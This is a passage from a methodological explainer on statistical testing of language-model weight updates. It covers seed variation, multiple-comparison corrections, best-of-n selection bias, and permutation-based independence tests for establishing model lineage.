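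Even this interval may be too narrow, because neighbouring layers aren't independent either. The average also hides differences between matrix types. The instruction update had a higher stable rank than the Wikipedia update in the value matrices (0.251 against 0.227) and the MLP down matrices (0.139 against 0.112), but a lower one in the MLP up matrices (0.072 against 0.085). Resampling whole layers keeps the mix of types fixed, so the interval doesn't reflect this variation between types.

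### Second seeds

You also can't tell from a layer interval whether a difference comes from the training data or from chance events in one run. Altaf compared two instruction runs of SmolLM2-360M that differed only in the seed and the sample of data, and the layer interval barely excluded zero. The two updates do differ slightly and consistently across layers, but the kind of data can't be the reason because it was the same in both runs.

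The table sets three differences in stable rank next to the largest shift between seeds.

| Difference | Estimate (95% layer interval) | Largest shift between seeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions minus Wikipedia, Qwen2.5 | +0.004 (−0.001 to +0.010) | 0.001 |
| Half-swapped minus real preferences, Qwen2.5 | +0.002 (0.000 to +0.004) | 0.001 |
| Instructions minus Wikipedia, SmolLM2 | +0.005 (+0.003 to +0.006) | 0.0003 |

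Learning real preferences might concentrate the update slightly, since the layer interval for the preference runs barely reaches zero. But the difference is only about twice the shift between two real runs, and Altaf trained the half-swapped control only once. In SmolLM2, the difference between instructions and Wikipedia is more than ten times the shift between seeds.

Two seeds still give only a rough idea of the variation between runs, as Altaf acknowledges. The formula that Phipson and Smyth give for comparing two groups shows how weak a purely rank-based test would be. With two instruction runs and two Wikipedia runs, there are six ways to choose which two of the four runs carry the instruction label. Even if both instruction runs have higher values than both Wikipedia runs, the p-value is 1/6, or 0.17. Three runs of each kind can give 1/20, and four can give 1/70. (For a test in both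 directions, these values double.)

A t-test can do better because it uses the size of the gap as well as the ranking. For SmolLM2, seed shifts of 0.0003 would give an interval of about 0.004 to 0.006. This assumes that the variation between runs is normally distributed, which four runs can't confirm.

If the claim is about a kind of training, a third training seed is usually more informative than another thousand noise draws, even though the draws take much less compute.

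### Many layers and many measures

In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "active" regions, because they had tested many small volumes of the scan without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces this mistake with BERT, a language model. It correlates the activations of an untrained, randomly initialised copy on 300 sentences from film reviews with whether each review is positive, and finds p < 0.05 for some combinations of layer and direction.

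Comparing every layer with noise carries the same risk. Altaf tested whether fine-tuning pushes towards frequent words by comparing the strongest direction of each layer's update with 50 random directions. With 24 layers and four kinds of training data, this took 96 tests, of which about five should pass the 95th percentile by chance. At least 15 did, nearly all in the last third of the network. But neighbouring layers may pass because of the same chance effect, and Altaf treats the result only as a pattern.

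The usual Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 96 tests, the threshold becomes 0.05/96, or about 0.0005. Each test needs at least 1,919 draws to reach that threshold, so no result could pass with 50.

Testing all the layers together takes far fewer draws:

1. Express each layer's value as a distance from its noise average, in standard deviations of the noise, and record the largest distance in the network.
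2. Draw noise for the whole network and record its largest distance in the same way.
3. Rank the real maximum among the random ones.

With 99 draws, this can give a p-value of 0.01 for the whole network. For that p-value to be exact, the averages and standard deviations should come from a separate set of draws or from pooling the real and random values.

Trying several measures has the same effect as testing several layers. A researcher who computes five rank measures and reports only the one with the largest gap has picked the measure for its result. The measures overlap too much to count as five independent tests, but the problem remains unless the researcher chooses one beforehand or reports all five.

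Altaf made about thirty comparisons when testing edits to Qwen3-0.6B, without correcting for multiple comparisons. Even if none of the edits had any effect, we would expect one or two of the 95% intervals to exclude zero. Shrinking the whole update raised pass@4 on GPQA-Diamond by 7.5 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 14.3, but Altaf discounts this gain because it could have arisen by chance among so many comparisons. The same edit's gain in pass@1 on GSM8K would easily remain significant after a correction for thirty tests.

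Correcting for multiple tests doesn't make up for a poor baseline. In the BERT example, a simple classifier trained on the random network's activations also predicts the sentiment better than chance, presumably because even random weights preserve some information about which words a sentence contains. A trained network's result could therefore be far above chance and still be no better than a random network's.

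### The best result against an average draw

Picking the best of several results can make noise look like an effect, even when there is only one final comparison. The best of 20 pure-noise results will be about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean on average, and it will exceed the 95th percentile of single draws 64% of the time. The same problem arises when researchers pick the best layer, seed, learning rate or checkpoint, or the best noisy copy in RandOpt.

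If a result was chosen from 20 runs, the baseline has to go through the same selection. Each repetition then takes 20 draws, and a p-value of 0.01 needs 99 repetitions, or 1,980 draws. Choosing the run on one set of questions and measuring it on another takes fewer draws and removes the luck that comes from the particular questions, but a run that is better on both sets may still be unusual.

### A null hypothesis that can be true

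A test against norm-matched noise rejects the null hypothesis for almost every training update. The draws exactly represent the hypothesis that the update is Gaussian noise, but nobody expects that of a trained update. Shuffling an update's entries has a similar weakness, because the entries of a gradient are not independent. Phipson and Smyth warn against permuting genes for the same reason.

A test is more informative when its null hypothesis could plausibly be true. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, asked whether two models started from independent random initial weights. They treat only the initial weights as random, so two models trained on the same data can still be independent. The test relies on a symmetry of the MLP blocks:

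1. Reordering the hidden units of an MLP, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes.
2. Before training, every order of the units is equally likely. Standard optimizers treat all units alike, so this remains true after training.
3. If the two models are independent, a copy of the first with its units reordered is therefore as likely to occur as the original. The reordered copies serve as the random draws.
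4. The p-value comes from ranking the similarity of the original pair among the similarities of the reordered pairs.

If one model descends from the other, each unit still resembles the unit in the same position in the other model, and reordering the units destroys this match. The p-values are exact regardless of the training data, and computing them doesn't require repeating the training. The assumptions would fail if, for example, each unit's learning rate depended on its position.

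Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models with the same architecture as Llama-7B, which form 210 pairs, 69 of them related. When they ranked the distance between two models' weights among the distances for 99 reordered copies, all the related pairs shown with Llama 2 had a p-value of 0.01, the lowest possible. Earlier work had found this distance unreliable because it is sometimes larger for related pairs than for unrelated ones. The ranking corrected for differences in scale between pairs.

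Zhu and colleagues get p-values below 0.01 without more random draws. They match each unit in one model to its most similar counterpart in the other, then measure how well the matching preserves the original order. If the models are independent, every matching is equally likely, so the distribution of this measure is known without simulation. They then combine the p-values from the 32 blocks with Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms. For Llama 2 and descendants such as Code Llama, the combined p-value was too small for a standard 64-bit number.

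Fisher's method requires independent p-values. Zhu and colleagues prove that theirs are independent under the null hypothesis, because the units of each block can be reordered separately. In a comparison between two kinds of training data, the p-values for different matrices are not guaranteed to be independent. If 168 matrices all reflected the same weak evidence, each with a p-value of 0.2, Fisher's method would give a combined p-value of about 10⁻¹¹.

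Someone could hide a model's origin from the exact test by reordering the model's units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues offer a second test that resists this. Its p-values aren't exact, but they were spread about evenly between 0 and 1 for the 141 unrelated pairs. A tiny p-value doesn't measure how closely two models are related. For the OLMo 2 checkpoints in the last section, the test should be able to rule out the unrelated base model, but it couldn't pick the true parent out of three late training runs that share an ancestor.
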